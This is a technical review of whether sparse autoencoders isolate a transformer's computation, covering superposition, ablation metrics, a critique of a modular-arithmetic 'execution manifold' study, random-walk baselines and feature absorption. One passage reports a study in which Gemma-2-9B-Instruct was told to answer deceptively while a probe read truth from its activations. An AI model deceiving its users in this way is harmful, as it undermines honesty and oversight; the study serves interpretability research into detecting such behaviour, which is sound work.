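# Can sparse autoencoders isolate the computation a model uses for a task?

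## What would it mean for a sparse autoencoder to isolate a computation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to help interpret a larger one. It takes the numbers the larger network produces at some point in its processing and rewrites them as a sum of a few components from a long list. People can often name what a component responds to, such as a city, a programming language or a position in a sequence. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal steps. They are a form of sparse dictionary learning, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as the most popular family of methods of its kind, but one with substantial practical and conceptual limitations.

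One of those limitations is that a component with a recognisable meaning may not be part of the network's computation. Before asking whether an SAE has isolated a computation, we need to define what an SAE produces and what would count as isolation.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a list of numbers, a vector, and this vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the activation instead of overwriting it:

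$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at the position. Both add their outputs to the activation, so the activation after layer ten is the original input plus the outputs of all ten layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive form as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

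Individual entries in an activation seldom have a clear meaning. A leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

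The price is interference. Suppose feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $w_j$ of length one, and the activation is the sum of all the $f_j w_j$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what happens when one reads feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto its direction:

$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j$$

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31. If the only feature present is one neighbour of feature $i$, at strength 1, the reading for feature $i$ is 0.31 when it should be zero. A threshold can filter that out. If both neighbours are present, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is harder to filter out, so the scheme depends on features being rare. Interference is easier to avoid in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with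 the number of dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that entries with several meanings can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So an interpretable dictionary is weak evidence about how the network stores information.

### The autoencoder and its loss

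If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. An SAE does so in two steps:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $h$ has one entry for each latent, and $h_i$ is the activation strength of latent $i$. The decoder then reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i h_i d_i$, where $b_d$ is a constant vector and $d_i$, column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds. These directions form the dictionary, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

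Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The L1 norm $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want few latents to be active, but gradient-based training can't minimise that number directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. They therefore penalise the L1 norm instead, which also pulls every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. The common TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) kept only the $k$ largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

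Neither term of the loss involves the larger network's answer, its weights or the task. Training finds directions that describe activations economically, and whether the network computes with those directions is left open. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case: an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, and would reveal no structure at all. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Latents are directions in activations, while a mechanism also involves what the weights do to those activations on the way to the next layer, and it is unclear how to get from one to the other. (Some researchers therefore train dictionaries to predict a layer's output from its input.)

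To find out whether a latent matters, researchers usually remove it. Zero-ablation of latent $j$ takes one line:

$$x' = x - h_j d_j$$

The network then continues from $x'$. This is equivalent to setting $h_j$ to zero while keeping the other latents and the reconstruction error. A rougher version feeds the network the reconstruction with $h_j$ set to zero, which also discards the error, so the effect of removing the latent is mixed with the effect of removing the error. The subtraction changes nothing on inputs where $h_j$ is already zero.

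### Execution and auxiliary features

We will use a task from *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) as a running example. The input is a sequence of 32 tokens. A few tokens are markers, and the token after each marker is a number from 0 to 7. The network must ignore everything else and output the sum of the marked numbers modulo 8, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 8. If the marked numbers are 5, 6 and 3, the sum is 14 and the answer is 6.

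The network has to find the markers, retrieve the marked numbers and add them. The execution is the addition, which turns the selected inputs into the answer. A latent that tracks the number or positions of the markers is an auxiliary feature. Xu, who drew this distinction, concluded that SAEs capture the auxiliary features but miss the execution.

The number of markers carries no information about the answer if the values are independent and uniformly random, because the sum of three such numbers leaves each remainder equally often, and so does the sum of four. But a latent that holds this count can be auxiliary and still be necessary. Attention computes weighted averages, with weights that sum to one. A network that attended equally to 5, 6 and 3 would get 14/3 and could not recover 14 without the count, even though the latent that held the count would do no adding.

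### Present, correlated, used

Suppose an SAE trained on this network has a latent that is active whenever the sequence contains exactly three markers. We could then make three claims, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activations. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the count from $x$. If the probe succeeds, the count can be recovered from $x$, but the network may not use it, because activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model used the information a probe had found by removing that information and observing the model's behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that a probe's accuracy does not correlate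 with a property's importance to the task.

A second claim is that this particular latent correlates with the count. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because somebody picked the latent by searching hundreds or thousands of them for the best match, and a long enough list will contain a good one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the best single latents in SAEs with core components frozen at random values predicted concepts about as accurately as those in fully trained SAEs.

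To show that an SAE latent isolates a computation, we need to intervene on the model and test whether it uses the latent to produce its answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the latents most closely aligned with a probe can differ greatly from those that most affect the model's answer. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that reads truth from the model's activations. They ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent's strength. Twelve latents appeared in the top hundred of both rankings.

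Ablating latents that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Latents that only the probe favoured flipped 6 percent, and random ones flipped 1 percent. Some of the gap between shared and probe-only latents arises because the researchers picked the shared latents partly for their influence on the output. The gap was also smaller in repeated tests, with rates of 10.5 percent for shared latents and 5.9 percent for probe-only ones over five resamplings, and 12.2 and 8.5 percent on held-out statements. Shared latents still flipped more answers each time, so alignment with a probe is a poor guide to whether the model uses a latent, though better than picking latents at random.

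### Three ways to be distributed

If we find no latent for the adding, calling the execution "distributed" is ambiguous, because the word covers at least three situations.

The addition might involve many latents of one dictionary. For example, sixty latents could each contribute a little, so that removing any one barely changes the answer but removing all sixty makes it wrong. The dictionary would then contain the computation, and ablating groups of latents would reveal it.

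The computation might also lie along a subspace that no single latent matches, such as a plane in activation space. For example, the network might store its running total as a position on a clock face with eight hours. Specifying that position takes two numbers, and an addition generally changes both. An SAE might represent the plane with parts of many latents, or leave some of it in the reconstruction error. The natural way to remove the computation would then be to remove the plane.

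Finally, the computation might be spread over several layers, token positions or (in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly) time steps. One layer could add 5 and 6, and a later one could add the 3. An SAE trained at a single layer learns only from that layer's activations, so it could at best contain a partial sum.

A search for an "adding latent" could fail in any of these cases. It could also fail because it used the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or training data, as Zhao warns.

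### What success would look like

An SAE would have isolated the execution if a small set of its latents were necessary, sufficient and specific to the task. Barez and colleagues give each condition a formula. Let $A$ be the intact network's average score, $A_{-S}$ its score after ablation of the set $S$, and $A_S$ its score when $S$ keeps its values and reference values replace everything else:

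$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{A_{-S}}{A}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_S}{A}$$

Specificity is the size of the ablation's effect on the target task, divided by the sum of its effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If removing $S$ lowers accuracy by 80 points on addition and by 20 points on a single control task, specificity is 0.8.

The raw scores need a baseline. If a network always adds correctly but guesses among eight remainders once $S$ is removed, $S$ scores only 0.875 on necessity, even though the network has lost all its ability to add. A set unrelated to the answer still scores 0.125 on sufficiency by chance. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every result with those for random sets of the same size.

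The set of latents must be small because the whole dictionary would trivially pass the first two tests, apart from its reconstruction error. There is no agreed cut-off, but a dozen latents out of several hundred would plainly count as small, and most of the dictionary would not. Perfect scores are unlikely. According to the same survey, proposed circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

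In the running example, the conditions rule out different latents that don't isolate the addition. A latent that merely correlates with the count fails on necessity if the network never uses it. If the network does need the count, the latent passes that test but fails on sufficiency, because the count alone doesn't determine the sum. Latents that hold 5, 6 and 3, not yet added, are harder to exclude. They could be both necessary and sufficient, since the later layers can still add the numbers. If the network could also report the largest marked number, these latents would fail on specificity, because removing them would destroy that ability too. A network trained only to add has no second task to compare, so a researcher needs a more direct test, such as moving the latents' values from one sequence to another and checking whether the answer changes by the predicted amount.

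## What did the modular arithmetic experiment do and find?

The SAE experiment is a small part of the study that introduced the marker task. Xu mainly studied how training changes a transformer's weights, and argued that they move within a subspace of only a few dimensions, the "execution manifold". When the SAE produced no latent for the addition, Xu attributed the addition to this subspace. The conclusion about SAEs therefore depends on both a result about latents and a result about weights, which need to be checked separately.

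### The task and the networks

Xu put one to six markers in each sequence, never side by side, and used modulus 8 in some runs and 16 in others.

The main results come from attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs. Their activations have 128 entries, and each layer has four 128-by-128 weight matrices of 16,384 numbers each. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much each position attends to the others. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what information a position passes on, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes that information into the activation.

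Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, here 64 sequences, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on that batch. Xu saved the weights every 100 steps and repeated each condition from 20 random starting points. During training, attention at the final token narrowed smoothly onto a few tokens, as one would expect if the network was learning to ignore the irrelevant ones. Networks trained on one to four markers mixed together learned all four cases, while networks that started with one marker and worked up to four got worse at the shorter cases along the way.

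### Effective rank

To measure how many dimensions the weights move in, take one matrix and flatten each saved copy into a list of 16,384 numbers. A training run then becomes a path through a space of 16,384 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points on this path vary most, then the perpendicular direction that holds most of the remaining variance, and so on. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction, the effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90 percent of the total:

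$$r_{90} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{16384}} \ge 0.9\right\}$$

If the first four directions hold 60, 20, 8 and 5 percent, the running totals are 60, 80, 88 and 93 percent, and the effective rank is 4.

Xu found effective ranks of 3 to 5 for all four attention matrices, with $W_V$ and $W_O$ lower than $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The paths settled into these few directions within the first 20 to 30 percent of training. Different starting points gave a similar number of directions, but the directions differed. Preliminary runs on modular multiplication gave effective ranks of 4 to 6. The figures for addition vary within the paper (the abstract has 3 to 4, and a note on the plot has about 2 to 3), but all are far smaller than 16,384.

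### The ablation of the latents

Xu also trained SAEs on the networks' intermediate activations. Three to five of the several hundred latents correlated strongly with features of the task, such as the number of markers or their positions. Setting these latents to zero at three stages of training reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest drop came early, when the network still made many mistakes, and the drops in the middle and at the end were negligible.

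Xu plots accuracy before and after the ablation but doesn't state the size of any drop in the text. The text also omits which layer the SAE read, its exact number of latents, its sparsity penalty and its reconstruction error. The reconstruction error matters most, because the running total might be in the part of the activations that a badly fitted SAE failed to reconstruct. The code is public, so other researchers could rerun the experiment and find these details.

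Xu concluded from the small drops that the latents capture peripheral correlates of the task, and that the addition is spread over the execution manifold and can't be split into sparse features. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because of how Xu picked the latents.

If the dictionary contained a latent that was active exactly when the marked numbers summed to 6 modulo 8, a search for latents that track counts and positions would miss it. The values are uniformly random, so the positions of the markers add no information about the answer beyond what the number of markers gives. Xu reports no search for latents that track the answer or a partial sum, and no ablation results for the several hundred latents that the search left out. The experiment therefore tested whether the network needs a few latents that track counts and positions, not whether any latent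 does the adding.

It is also unclear whether Xu removed the selected latents together or one at a time. The methods section describes zeroing individual latents. If three latents all track the count, removing one may leave the other two to supply it. Each single ablation would then have little effect, even if the network depends on the count.

Xu does not report a matched control, which would ablate other latents equal in number and similar in activity. Without one, a "small" drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the selected latents matter more than others. Suppose zeroing them lowers accuracy by two points. The selected latents would be far more important than most if zeroing matched latents lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but no more important if it also lowered accuracy by two points.

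### A control that changed another result

The same paper shows how much a baseline can matter. Xu wanted to know whether the order of training updates affects the weights. One can update a network on batch A and then B, start again and update on B and then A, and subtract one set of final weights from the other. The difference, called a commutator, is zero if the order has no effect.

The commutators were large, but more than 95 percent of their magnitude lay outside the execution manifold. Xu took this to mean that order hardly matters inside it. But a subspace of a few dimensions contains very little of almost any vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. A random subspace of $K$ dimensions in a space of $P$ dimensions captures about $\sqrt{K/P}$ of a random vector's length. For 4 dimensions out of 16,384, that is about 1.6 percent.

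In a corrected version, Xu compared the execution manifold with random subspaces of the same size. The manifold captured about ten times as much of the commutators as the random subspaces did early in training, and about twice as much late in training. The order-dependence was therefore concentrated in the manifold relative to chance, although the first analysis had found almost none there. Xu did not run a similar comparison for the SAE ablation.

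### Does the network use the latents early in training?

Xu also describes the latents in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the results, Xu writes that they "do not causally contribute to core execution at any stage", but in the discussion, that sparse features are "most relevant early and mid-training", when the network is developing the mechanism that finds and retrieves the marked numbers.

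These are hard to reconcile even if the latents serve the retrieval and not the addition. A network that can't retrieve the numbers can't add them, so removing latents that the retrieval needs should lower accuracy, but in mid-training it hardly did. The early drop in accuracy fits the discussion better, although an inaccurate network may be easier to disturb, whatever is removed. Without a control at each stage, we can't tell which explanation is right.

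### Directions in weights and directions in activations

Even a perfect ablation experiment would not link the latents to the execution manifold, because the two belong to different spaces. The manifold consists of directions in which the weights move during training. A latent has a direction in activation space. Suppose training changes a matrix along only three directions:

$$\Delta W(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(t)\, B_i$$

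Each $B_i$ is a fixed 128-by-128 matrix, and the three numbers $c_i(t)$ are all that varies over time. For an input activation $x$, the matrix's output changes by

$$\Delta W(t)\,x = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(t)\, B_i x$$

For any single $x$, this change lies in a space of at most three dimensions, but the directions $B_i x$ depend on $x$, so the next input can bring three new ones. For example, with one weight direction and $B_1$ equal to the identity matrix, the change is $c_1 x$, which can cover all 128 dimensions over many inputs. But if each $B_i$ turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector $u_i$, three weight directions change the activations in at most three dimensions. The effective rank is small in both cases, so it doesn't determine how many activation dimensions the computation occupies.

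Xu's abstract makes parameter space and activation space easy to confuse, because it gives the dimension of parameter space as 128, which is the width of the activations. Comparing 3 or 4 dimensions with 128 suggests a low-dimensional part of activation space that an SAE either finds or misses, but the study doesn't measure one. It may exist, since other researchers have found networks that do modular addition by placing numbers on circles, but finding it would require analyzing activations.

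Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time. Starting from the initial weights, Xu put back the learned change one principal direction at a time. It took between 5 and 10 directions to bring both tasks above 90 percent accuracy. Xu then kept only the strongest components of the learned change in each weight matrix. With 64 components, which limit the change in a matrix's output to 64 dimensions, accuracy was at chance, about 1 percent. With all 128, it was above 99 percent on both tasks. A few weight directions were therefore enough even though 64 output dimensions per matrix were too few, so one can't infer a small activation subspace from a small effective rank. These networks had MLPs and a different training method, so the numbers don't transfer to the marker task.

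The same experiment casts doubt on the 90 percent threshold. The directions that restored accuracy held 99.2 to 99.9 percent of the variance, and in some runs a network with one direction fewer still performed at chance. Xu also shrank the entire learned change by 5 percent. Accuracy fell to chance, even though the squared length of the resulting error was only 0.25 percent of the change's squared length. A subspace that holds 90 percent of the variance could therefore easily lack something the network needs.

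### How low is an effective rank of 3 to 5?

A path through 16,384 dimensions that fits into four sounds remarkable, but paths made of purely random steps do nearly as well. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA gives for a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance in the $k$-th component is

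$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The principal components of such a walk trace cosine waves over time. The first is half a wave, the second is a full wave, and so on. Because the walk accumulates its steps, slow waves grow larger than fast ones, and each component's variance is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. The first component holds 61 percent of the variance, the first five hold 89.0 percent, and the first six hold 90.7 percent, so the effective rank of pure noise is 6.

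Training is not pure noise, because the weights also drift towards lower error. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the first component then picks out the direction of the drift. A steady drift is a straight line over time, which has nearly the same shape as half a cosine wave, so almost all of its variance adds to the first component's share. If drift makes up a fraction $q$ of the total variance, the first $k$ components hold approximately

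$$q + (1-q)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{6}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

The table gives this total in percent for four amounts of drift.

| Components | No drift | Drift 15% | Drift one third | Drift one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| 5 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| 6 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.3 |

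The effective ranks are 6, 5, 4 and 3, so a random walk with moderate drift reproduces the whole range that Xu found, without any modular arithmetic. Real networks can look much like a random walk with drift. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, the variances matched those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger.

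An effective rank of 3 to 5 is therefore no reason to believe that Xu found the subspace where the network adds. The weights in the marker task may still have followed a structured path, since such a path can have the same effective rank as a random one.

In a follow-up, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 to study grokking, the delayed jump in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to answer new ones correctly. Xu compared the path of the attention weights with a random walk. The path's first component held 68 to 83 percent of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline. That rules out a walk without drift, but by the formula above, a walk whose drift makes up 18 to 57 percent of the variance would give the same first-component shares.

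A better test is whether the concentration depends on the network having learned the arithmetic, and these results do not fit the execution manifold well. Grokking in these experiments generally needs weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, but networks that Xu trained without weight decay also had moderately high concentration. With three tasks at once, the order was reversed, and a network that only memorised had the higher concentration. Its first component held 70 to 80 percent, compared with 50 to 55 percent in a network that learned to generalise.

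The training method can also shape the path. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, followed a language model with 51 million weights as it trained on simple stories. One direction accounted for 78 to 81 percent of the squared displacement in each layer. These percentages are not comparable with those above because this analysis did not subtract the average displacement first. The accumulated updates pointed along this direction, but the gradients of single batches barely did. Xu attributed this to AdamW, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. With SGD, which the marker experiment used, the path was close to a straight line. A low-dimensional path can therefore appear in a model whose main task is unrelated to modular arithmetic.

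### Interventions on the manifold

To test directly whether the execution manifold does the addition, one could remove the part of a trained network's learned weight change that lies in the manifold and compare the damage with that from removing a random subspace. The study of the marker task doesn't report this test.

The follow-ups intervene, mostly on training. In the grokking experiments, Xu split each gradient into a part inside a 16-dimensional manifold and a part outside it, then weakened or removed the outside part. Removing all of it prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. Using a random 16-dimensional subspace instead had the same effect, and Xu accepts that any constraint this tight is too restrictive. When Xu removed only a quarter to three quarters of the outside part, the networks generalised later than usual, while the same treatment with a random subspace made almost no difference.

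This intervention leaves movement along the manifold alone and weakens everything else. It therefore shows that the network needs the other directions, whereas Xu concluded that generalisation requires movement along the manifold. The random comparison is also weaker than it looks. A random 16-dimensional subspace of the 290,000 weights contains about 0.7 percent of the length of a typical gradient, so halving the rest nearly halves the whole gradient, and AdamW largely cancels a change of scale.

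The multi-task experiments support the same conclusion. When Xu deleted 10 percent of the gradient outside the manifold at each step, networks learning two or three tasks failed to generalise within the allotted 50,000 or 60,000 steps. Networks learning two tasks did generalise when Xu deleted 50 percent, but only after a long delay, and Xu has no firm explanation for this. In the marker study, Xu described the directions outside the manifold as a buffer that absorbs interference between updates while the computation proceeds inside. If that were all they did, removing a tenth of the gradient there should not stop a network from learning to add. However, these experiments concern how a network learns, and a trained network might not rely on the same directions.

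### Networks with MLPs

Xu also added MLPs, which most current language models have, to the marker networks. The weights then moved in more dimensions, with no clear collapse onto three or four, and the networks generalised less well after comparable training. Xu suggests that MLPs disrupt the simple geometry. Another possible explanation, given the weaker generalisation, is that these networks had not finished learning the task.

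MLPs can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers in both sets of grokking experiments had them and their weights still moved mostly in a few directions. Those experiments also differed in optimiser, weight decay, modulus and input length, and no experiment varies these one at a time. For the marker task, the claim that execution lies on a low-dimensional manifold covers only networks without MLPs.

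### What the study establishes

Despite these objections, the ablation result supports a narrower conclusion. In a small network with a fully specified task, an SAE produced a few latents that correlated strongly with the number and positions of the markers. Removing them from a network that already performed well hardly changed its accuracy, so these latents were not necessary, even though they had a clear meaning and correlated strongly with the task.

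There is almost no evidence about whether the latents carry the addition. Xu describes the addition as distributed over directions in weight space, but it could still be carried in the activations by one latent, many latents or none.

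## What do sparse autoencoders recover from intermediate activations?

Xu found latents for counts and positions but did not report looking for latents that track the sum. Other researchers have studied more generally which features SAEs find and miss, and their results suggest that the training objective favours some features regardless of how the network uses them.

### What the objective rewards

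Take a feature of strength $s$ whose direction matches one latent and is perpendicular to all the others. With an L1 penalty, the strength $z$ of that latent affects the loss only through

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The minimum is at $z = s - \lambda/2$ if $s$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and at zero otherwise, so the SAE drops every feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ and shrinks all the others by $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the SAE drops a feature of strength 0.15 even if the next layer multiplies it by a hundred and the answer depends on it, but keeps a feature of strength 5, shrunk to 4.8, even if no later layer uses it.

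Frequency matters too, because training minimises the average loss over many activations and the dictionary has a fixed number of latents. A latent for something that occurs in one in 20 activations lowers the average loss far more than an equally strong latent for something that occurs in one in 100,000. Training therefore favours strong and common features, whether or not later layers use them.

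### Cues and varied components

A feature can also be hard to represent because it is spread over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied this problem for reasoning. When a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, words such as "wait" keep recurring, while the reasoning itself takes a different form each time. They modelled such an activation as

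$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{k-1} I_{k-1}\right)$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the recurring cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ measures the total strength of the varied component. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions exactly, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty.

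Their Theorem 3.1 limits how much of the varied component the latents recover, measured by average squared size:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|^2 \le b^2\,\Psi(u), \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}, \qquad \Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The quantity $u$ is the threshold $\lambda/2$ divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate of the varied component. Spreading the component over more directions makes each coordinate smaller, so fewer of them exceed the threshold.

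For example, if $\lambda/b = 0.4$, the threshold is $0.2b$. In 25 dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of $0.2b$, about a third of the coordinates exceed the threshold, and the theorem limits the recovered share to 48 percent. In 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is $0.1b$, fewer than one in twenty coordinates exceed the threshold, and the limit is 5 percent. A cue of strength $b$ loses only $0.2b$, so it keeps 80 percent of its size.

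The comparison needs two adjustments. The theorem measures squared size, and on that scale the cue keeps 64 percent. The limits are also loose. The proof contains an exact formula for the recovered share,

$$2\left[(1+u^2)\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr) - u\,\phi(u)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table gives the results for $\lambda/b = 0.4$, with a row for two dimensions added.

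| Component | Dimensions | Upper limit (% of squared size) | Exact share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue of strength $b$ | 1 | – | 64 |
| Varied | 2 | above 100 | 62 |
| Varied | 25 | 48 | 15 |
| Varied | 100 | 5 | 1 |

The two-dimensional row applies to modular addition, because a running total stored as a position on a circle needs only two dimensions. At this strength, the total would survive almost as well as a cue. The theorem therefore gives hardly any reason to expect an SAE to miss a sum modulo 8, although it does give a reason to expect one to miss a process that varies along a hundred dimensions.

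A similar limit holds for TopK autoencoders, which keep the $K$ largest latents. They recover at most a share

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

of the varied component. With $K = 5$ and 1,000 dimensions, that is about 9 percent, while a cue among the five largest coordinates comes through intact.

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation, because it analyses a fixed dictionary and leaves out training. Its noise model is also close to the worst case for a sparse code. If each piece of reasoning used only one of the 100 directions, at strength $b$, an SAE with the right dictionary would keep 64 percent of the reasoning's squared size, the same share as for the cue. The result therefore depends on whether reasoning is spread thinly over many directions at once, which is an empirical question.

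### Tests of "reasoning" latents

Researchers often look for latents that represent reasoning by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't. A latent that activates only on the word "wait" would pass this comparison. To find out how common such latents are, Ma and colleagues tested SAEs for six open language models, mostly at middle-to-late layers. For each SAE, they picked the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into the ordinary text and measured its activation again.

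In the main experiments, inserting the tokens raised the strength of 45 to 90 percent of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Over all 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and selection method, the range was 43 to 96 percent. But an increase of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and these figures use the best result from several ways of inserting the tokens. If we count only increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23 to 66 percent in the main experiments and only 1 to 8 percent in the two Gemma-2 models.

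In Llama-3.1-8B, mathematical reasoning text raised the selected latents by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, while inserting a few tokens into web text raised them by 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the increases were 0.64 and 0.28. Recurring words can therefore account for most of the increase from reasoning text in some models, but not all.

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, was used to search for counterexamples to the idea that the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens detect reasoning. It generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected, based on passages that activated it. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, such as formal academic prose, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. The search ran for up to ten rounds per latent. In the main experiments it covered 248 latents, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning latents.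 Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

A search this persistent might find exceptions for almost any latent, even one that everybody agrees represents a concept. The result would be more informative if we knew how many latents for simpler concepts pass the same procedure. The definition was also strict. A latent had to respond to reasoning but not to the phrases that usually come with it, and it had to stay active when the wording changed, so a latent that responded partly to reasoning and partly to those phrases would fail.

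They also ran a small steering test, adding the directions of three top-ranked latents, one at a time, to the activations of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. This result is weak evidence about whether the latents take part in reasoning, since adding a large vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model.

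Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents selected by comparing two kinds of text. Reasoning could still be spread over many latents, or take a form that no single latent can capture.

### Feature absorption

A latent with a clear meaning can still be inactive on some tokens that fit that meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE latent for Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" was active instead.

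The sparsity penalty explains why a general "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on the word "short". Whenever the feature "short" is present, the feature "starts with S" is present too. Suppose both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Two separate latents would add $2\lambda$ to the L1 penalty. A single latent along $f_1 + f_2$ gives the same reconstruction at strength $\sqrt{2}$ and adds only $1.41\lambda$. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

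They reproduced it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, more common one. The latent for the common feature switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

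Chanin and colleagues checked which latent Gemma-2-2B used to spell "short". The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it.

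Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested in the study, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A latent's label can therefore be misleading in ablation experiments. Zeroing the "starts with S" latent does nothing on "short", because the latent is already at zero there, although the model does use the first letter. Zeroing a latent that looks like a detector for one word can also remove more general information that the model needs.

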